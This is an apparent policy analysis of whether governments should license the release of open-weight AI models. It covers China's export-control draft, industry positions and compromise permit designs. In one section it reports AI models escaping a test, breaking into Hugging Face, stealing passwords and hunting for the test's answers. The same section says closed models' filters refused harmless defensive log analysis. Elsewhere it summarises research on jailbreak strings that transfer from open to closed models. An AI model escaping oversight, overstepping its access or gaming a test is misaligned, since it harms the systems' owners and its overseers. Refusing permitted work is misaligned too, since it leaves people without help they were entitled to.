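MacCarthy is right about businesses. A bank won't run a model that its cloud company has removed and its lawyers have forbidden. Casual misusers might also give up if they had to find a foreign site and rent a foreign server. But a criminal group or a hostile government would lose very little, and at those prices it wouldn't need its own hardware. Defenders would lose more. If American sites had been forbidden to host or use GLM-5.2 in July, Hugging Face couldn't have used it, while attackers abroad still could have.

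The objection about publication abroad is much weaker against a permit for a first release at home. The law then has to bind only the developer, which holds the only copy and usually has offices, staff and money to lose. If the developer obeys, criminals cannot download the weights. Permits are therefore best used to stop the release of new dangerous weights, and a ban on foreign weights that are already public is a poor substitute.

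### China's rules and the scholars' proposals

The most capable foreign open models come from China, so the value of an American permit depends heavily on what the Chinese government allows. Webster has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that it considered the risk of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable.

China's main generative AI regulation, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The regulation doesn't apply to developers that offer no service to the Chinese public, and it doesn't require a separate permit for publishing weights. Graylin and colleagues found that regulators were still much more concerned with political content than with help with weapons or loss of control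 over AI.

In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including open-weight ones. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security crime. Reuters' sources said that officials had not decided anything and that any limits might apply only to future models, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. That month, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin they had felt no pressure to stop publishing.

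Chinese legal scholars have gone further than their government. At a roundtable in May, convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator before publishing it.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
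- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle not be published at all, or only within a strictly controlled group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The court hosted Chen's proposal but did not adopt it. In late July, when the idea of tiers was still not law, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained it to a wide audience. Cheung and Wang read this as a sign of growing support.

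### The October draft

The Ministry of Commerce took its first formal step on 16 October, when it and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports (商务部, 2026). It invited comments until 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone who transfers a listed technology abroad, or licenses it for use there, must first register the export and state the recipient, purpose and expected price.

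The draft would restrict open releases only lightly. It leaves out technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, much as the American rules exclude published software. A ministry spokesman said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that a developer open-sourcing a listed AI technology would get an automatic licence, so it could practically file and publish. The controls would cover models containing restricted technology when companies deploy them abroad, but not foreigners' access through an online service (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The American review framework reportedly does nearly the reverse.

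Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the new procedure. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, while 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) called it a completed registration. "Registration" fits the announcement better, because the announcement requests information and sets no safety test. MiniMax's registration covered some models that it had not yet released, so officials now hear about at least some open releases in advance. This allows the government to ask a company to delay a release, whether the procedure is called approval or registration.

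The draft therefore resembles Chen's lowest tier much more than his upper two, though it could become stricter for models capable of hacking. It lists 40 technologies, including some from medicine and solar power, and would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The banned group includes AI-driven generation of malicious code, and the restricted group includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A good general-purpose model can do both. If officials decided that such a model contained the banned technology, an automatic licence would presumably not be available, and China would be banning the publication of its strongest hacking models.

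Beijing has good reasons not to block open releases yet. Open models win foreign users for Chinese companies that lack the chips to serve all those users themselves, and they give Chinese chipmakers models to design for. Banks and the military can run them offline without depending on a supplier. Webster expects a change only if the danger clearly outweighs these benefits, for instance after a disaster that people trace to a Chinese model. He adds that Chinese officials may expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block Chinese releases.

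If Beijing stopped publication at some level of danger, D would grow for every American refusal at that level. D might then depend on Mistral in France, or on some developer that nobody is watching yet.

### Prospects for an agreement

The two governments could try together to move A back. One could use a permit and the other an export catalogue, as long as both refused to let companies publish models above an agreed limit. This promise would be unusually easy to check, because each side could download the other's published models and test them, whereas secret training is hard to detect. A government could still cheat by letting an anonymous group leak the weights.

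Agreement seems most likely on biological weapons, because a pandemic would harm both countries. Agreement on hacking is harder, because both governments hack and would want to keep their best tools. Several Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Graylin and colleagues, who thought proposals about criminals misusing AI had better prospects than proposals about losing control of it. They suggest starting with a shared vocabulary for incidents and tests that both sides recognise, and point to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies followed without trusting each other.

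The Chinese participants doubted that Washington would honour an agreement, and they most often asked for Chinese companies to be removed from American blacklists. The US Commerce Department has since added an Alibaba subsidiary to one. In October, however, a Chinese government spokesman said that China wanted to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. A common limit on publishing weights would be a natural subject for such talks, but neither government has publicly proposed such a limit.

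## What do the two sides disagree about, and what compromises have been proposed?

The American debate over open weights intensified in late July 2026. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, and companies had heard that officials might ban Chinese open models. Participants disagreed about whether the developer of a very capable model should have to pass a test before publishing it, and about who would gain from such a rule. Hardly any of them wanted to ban open weights in general.

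### Who holds which view

On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter defending open weights. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include publishers of weights such as Meta, Amazon and Mistral, the hosting site Hugging Face, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and research groups such as EleutherAI. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

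The letter doesn't mention permits or compulsory testing, so a company could sign it and still support both. Google signed it ten days after Demis Hassabis, who runs its DeepMind laboratory, proposed a testing system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his proposal, frontier models would eventually have to pass a test before release in the United States, and the rule could cover open models as well as closed ones. OpenAI also signed, and Altman wants an American-led international body to certify AI companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

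Commercial interests explain a good deal of this. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Replit, a coding company that builds on other developers' models, told Forlini that it welcomed the pressure Chinese models put on prices (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Forlini suspects that OpenAI was worried about the government dictating which models companies may offer, as it had just done to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google backed the letter but were not founding members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched three days later to build open security tools (StorageReview, *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*).

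Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. On 27 July Amodei published a statement saying the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but he didn't think it would stop anyone dangerous. Instead he wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He would use the tests to find out whether open weights are riskier, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make them safer. The statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails, though in his June essay Amodei proposed letting the government block it.

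David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

People with no frontier model to sell are also divided. Lambert, who studies open models, thinks that publishing the weights of Claude Mythos in July would have done fairly little harm. But he expects later models to be more dangerous, and he wants the best ones to stay closed for several months before anyone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. He isn't entirely neutral, since his newsletter, Interconnects, signed the letter. Mowshowitz takes the opposite view in his essay *On Kimi K3*, which has a section headed "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

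Much of this argument dates from 2023. That July, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He warned that strict licensing and surveillance of AI would probably fail, or backfire by concentrating power and perhaps undoing some of what the Enlightenment achieved. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) agreed that openness had done more good than harm so far, but they expected some near-future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They listed licensing among the ways a government could enforce limits on publication.

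### Ball's economic case and Stout's reply

Dean Ball, whom Scientific American identifies as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued against open weights for reasons that have little to do with safety. He posted his argument on X on 17 July, about a week before OpenAI signed the letter, and another user reposted it in full (onusoz, 2026).

Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. If customers can get nearly the same ability for free, closed developers earn less and investors spend less on data centres. Ball thinks governments could end up paying for training instead, which he called "full AI communism". He recalled that when he worked in government, people lobbied him to support a federal data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train subsidised models and give them away. He didn't ask for a ban, and said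 he might accept the risk from models at K3's level.

Stout (2026) replied in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, on a law and economics blog, that a commodity is not communism. Private companies supply open-source software, even though it is free to everyone. Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of Windows and then became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business, so profits moved to other products. Stout also thinks Ball contradicts himself. Free models are little threat to investment if customers keep paying for the best ones, and if customers stop paying, they have decided that the best models aren't worth the price.

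Companies do fund free models when they sell something that goes with them, as Nvidia and Amazon do. But timing resolves the supposed contradiction. Suppose a closed model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month until somebody publishes an equal one, then earns almost nothing. If the equal model appears after ten months, the developer has taken in $5 billion and will probably invest again. If it appears after four, the developer has taken in only $2 billion and lost $1 billion, even though customers valued the model just as highly.

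Lambert accepts Ball's economic argument and welcomes slower investment, which he thinks would give society more time to deal with new abilities and leave less power with a few laboratories. He doubts the effect is strong enough to ruin OpenAI or Anthropic.

Whichever side is right, protecting investment is a bad reason to refuse a permit. Officials who kept one company's weights private to protect another company's profits would be pursuing industrial policy in the name of safety. A permit law should therefore allow refusal only on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

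### Would permits entrench the largest firms?

Ball's argument also supports the oldest objection to permits, which is that they protect established companies from competition. If free models reduce closed developers' profits, a rule that keeps free models off the market will increase those profits. Stout warns that a ban would give a few American firms a legally protected advantage. Even if most applicants could get a permit, some would get one more easily than others. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder.

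Amodei and Hassabis would both exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Sacks was not persuaded and said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answered in Fortune that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The exemption deals fairly well with the cost of applying, because a company that can pay for frontier training can also pay for the paperwork, but it doesn't help small companies that wanted to use a refused model. Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, might easily survive a refusal, while the firms that would have built products on its weights would keep paying OpenAI or Anthropic. How much this matters depends on how often officials refuse permits. If they block one strong open model in twenty, the other nineteen will still hold prices down, but blocking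 all the best ones would prove the critics right.

Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that restricting American open releases would send users to Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. In that case, the restrictions would mainly strengthen Alibaba and Moonshot.

Openness may not prevent power from becoming concentrated either. Nobel and colleagues warn that large technology companies can use it to entrench their power. A company that earns its money from chips or cloud computing can afford to give away the kind of model that a smaller rival has to sell.

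No country has had a general release permit system for long enough to measure any of this. For now, the fear of entrenchment is a strong argument against a broad permit with vague standards, but a much weaker one against a narrow permit that officials rarely refuse.

### Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

The best-known evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system got in through a dataset containing malicious code, stole passwords and access keys, and spread through several groups of the company's computers over a weekend. The company noticed the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts.

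The security team then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log to leading closed models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Fable had returned to the market about two weeks earlier with a new filter that blocked harmless requests more often, which may have contributed to the problem.

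The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the passwords in the log left the company's systems. The intruders turned out to be the OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, and they were looking for the test's answers.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls on policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Hugging Face earns its money from open models and later signed the letter, but it drew a narrower lesson in its disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

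That narrower lesson seems right. Defenders sometimes need a model that will read malicious code and that they can run in private. A closed developer could check who the defenders are and relax the filters for them, much as Anthropic did for selected partners with Mythos 5, but it would have more trouble letting them run the model in private. Still, Hugging Face managed with a model about four months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need the most capable weights as soon as they exist.

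Judging by CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 would have helped an attacker just as readily. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* makes the same point about frontier-class open models in general, and adds that most companies' security teams lack the hardware and skill to run one. The attack itself provides little evidence about open weights, because closed models carried it out.

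Amodei rejects the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and thinks it at least as likely to favour attackers. Seger and colleagues suggest examining the question using factors proposed by the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. These are whether attackers or defenders could have got the knowledge without the publication, whether they can use it, how many people will help look for solutions, how well the solutions work, and how easily they spread. For ordinary software, these factors favour defenders, because attackers would often find the flaws anyway, programmers can usually fix them completely, and automatic updates deliver the fixes.

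Seger and colleagues argue that faults in AI models are harder to fix than faults in ordinary software, because developers often can't find the cause and their fixes tend to be partial. Their argument is about flaws in the model itself, such as a safeguard that users can get around. The signatories are mostly thinking of people who use a model to find flaws in other software, which programmers can fix with an ordinary patch. An open model could therefore help a company fix its web server even if nobody can fix the model's own safeguards.

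That second benefit is much smaller in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even if all went well. By the questions above, defences are slow to develop, and they are also slow to spread because a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. The letter discusses cybersecurity at some length but doesn't mention biology. A permit rule could reasonably be more lenient about hacking ability than about biological ability.

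### Does outside scrutiny make models safer?

The letter's signatories also argue that a large community of researchers will find faults that a closed developer would miss. Seger and colleagues agree that outsiders find faults, but doubt that this makes a published model safe.

One case supports both views. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues cite this as a danger of open weights, since studying one model exposed weaknesses in others. It is also an example of successful scrutiny, because the developers of the closed models learned about the problem from researchers rather than criminals.

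Access to training data can matter as much as access to weights. Nobel and colleagues describe an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. Nobody outside the company that held a private dataset could have checked it this way. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, so they don't allow this kind of check either.

Finding a fault helps only if people install the fix. Many users neglect updates to ordinary software, even though those updates benefit them. Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so somebody who uses an image generator to make nudes has a reason to keep the old version. Scrutiny after publication therefore improves a developer's next model more than the one researchers examined.

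Seger and colleagues would rather give selected researchers and auditors deeper access before release, without publishing the weights. This finds faults while the developer can still act on them, but the developer normally chooses the researchers and may prefer friendly ones. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues could attack 21 open-weight models without asking anyone's permission, and AISI had to put off its fuller tests of Kimi K3 until the weights were public. If an authority wanted private access to replace publication, it would have to choose the testers itself and let them publish what they find.

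Allowing outside scrutiny is a good reason to keep publishing models somewhat behind the frontier, since researchers can learn a great deal from them at modest risk, but it does little to justify publishing a model that no outsider has yet examined.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

The burden of proof matters mainly when tests don't show clearly whether a model is harmless or dangerous. It decides those cases, and they may be common.

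The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Read literally, this would mean waiting until a published model had harmed someone, and nobody could then withdraw it. The signatories may only have meant that officials need evidence and shouldn't assume closed models are safer. Seger and colleagues want the developer to assess the risks before publication, including what others could do by fine-tuning the model. They note that a model too dangerous to publish now may become safe to publish later as defences improve. Amodei wants testing, rather than assumptions, to settle the question, but he doesn't explain which side should prevail if the tests are inconclusive.

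The case for caution rests on the fact that a developer can still publish next year but can't take back what it published last year. A simple comparison shows when waiting is worthwhile:

q × H > B

B is the benefit that users lose during the wait, H is the harm the model would do if it proved dangerous, and q is the chance that the wait reveals such a danger in time to stop the release. Suppose Larch's model would be worth $50 million a month to its users, so that a six-month wait costs them $300 million. If the possible harm is $20 billion, waiting is worthwhile when q is above 1.5%. If the harm is $500 million, q has to be above 60%.

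The numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate q well. The formula also assumes that testers use the time and that no foreign laboratory publishes an equivalent model meanwhile. Still, it suggests that the burden of proof should not be the same for all models. In most cases, officials should have to justify a refusal. Once there are signs that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, its developer should have to show that it is safe, to the extent that *Freedman* allows.

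Howard's fear of concentrated power complicates the argument, because a permit system may be hard to undo as well. Agencies rarely close, and companies that profit from a rule will lobby to keep it. Congress could reduce this risk by making the permit law expire after a few years unless lawmakers renew it.

### Designs that leave room for publication

Several compromises fall between free publication and a general permit. Suppose Larch finishes a model on 1 January that is as good at hacking as the best closed models, and a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable one on 1 June. If Larch's model passes whatever tests apply, the results under each compromise would be roughly as follows.

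| Design | When Larch could publish | What publishers give up | What supporters of permits give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor before restricting | 1 January | Very little for now | Power over the first dangerous release |
| Staged release | After the last stage, perhaps 1 July | Months in which to be first | Control after the last stage |
| Same testing duty for open and closed models | About 31 January | Their choice of date | Extra caution about weights nobody can recall |
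| Safe harbour | When it meets the standard | Time and money spent on meeting it | Some legal remedies if the standard proves too low |
| Approval by default | 15 February, after 45 days | Six weeks | The option to delay when in doubt |
| Exemption for models no more capable than public ones | 1 June | The chance to be first | A limit of their own choosing |

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended monitoring open-weight models before restricting them. President Biden had ordered a report on the subject, and the agency received 332 public comments. In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions but did not rule out needing them later. It wanted the government to collect evidence, with compulsory audits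 if necessary, judge it against thresholds set in advance, and restrict access to models if the risks grew.

NTIA also recommended measuring how long open models take to match closed ones, which AISI estimates at four to seven months. Officials could then treat a dangerous ability in a closed model as a warning that open models will soon have it. The plan would fail if an open model developed the ability first, and NTIA admitted that evidence of a danger might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model that posed it. Officials would also need legal power to act on a warning within a few months, which Congress has not clearly given them.

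With staged release, Larch might sell access in January, give the weights to chosen researchers in March and publish them in July. Seger and colleagues recommend this approach. Lambert wants closed models to stay a few months ahead, which would have a similar effect across the industry. Z.ai used staged release on a small scale when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The early stages show how people use the model with its filters on, but reveal less about what they would do without them. Somebody also has to be able to cancel the last stage, and a company that has promised to publish its weights in July will be reluctant to break that promise because of an ambiguous test result.

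Hassabis made the most detailed proposal for requiring tests of AI models regardless of how developers release them. He would base the testing body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American securities industry funds and the government oversees. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. AI companies would probably provide most of the money, which could make the body too friendly to them. Hassabis wants independent experts to hold a majority on its board and open-source developers to have seats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

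Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the plan as part of an emerging consensus on outside testing and thought Anthropic's proposal was somewhat tougher (*Import AI 465*, 2026).

Treating open and closed models alike is hard. A test with the filters on is too easy for published weights, while one with the filters off may fail a closed model for abilities its customers could never reach. A fair rule would set one limit on acceptable danger and test each model in the form people could get. Hassabis also proposes that the body regularly update its definition of a frontier model. Like any trigger tied to the state of the art, this could exempt dangerous open models.

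The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes making this protection a safe harbour, available only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass an independent risk evaluation. It is the only one of these designs meant to increase the number of open releases. Evaluators could feel pressure from the schedule to pass a model that is nearly safe enough, and a laboratory that wanted to keep all its models closed could decline the offer.

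A safe harbour could also protect developers from lawsuits if their models pass a tampering test, as suggested earlier for SB 1047. But if the test proved too easy, victims might get no compensation, and developers would have less reason to look for dangers the test didn't cover.

Approval by default lets Larch publish if officials miss their deadline, much as *Freedman* would require for films. Hassabis allows up to 30 days for review but doesn't specify what happens if the review is unfinished by then. Approval by default protects developers from a slow agency but shifts the risk to the public. An agency that received eight applications in a month and could test only three would have to let five models through unexamined or object to them without evidence. It could cope better if a quick first test showed which models needed the full examination.

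The last design exempts any model that is no more capable than one already public, on the ground that it adds little risk. Amazon could probably have published Ergo under this rule if Ergo was no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at anything dangerous. Officials would have to compare the two models directly on dangerous tasks, after hostile fine-tuning of both. They would also have to decide how much measurement error to allow, since a generous margin would let small increases in dangerous ability add up. Larch's customers would get an American alternative to the Chinese model at little extra risk. But foreign publishers would in effect set the American limit, because American developers could never be the first to publish a new level of dangerous ability.
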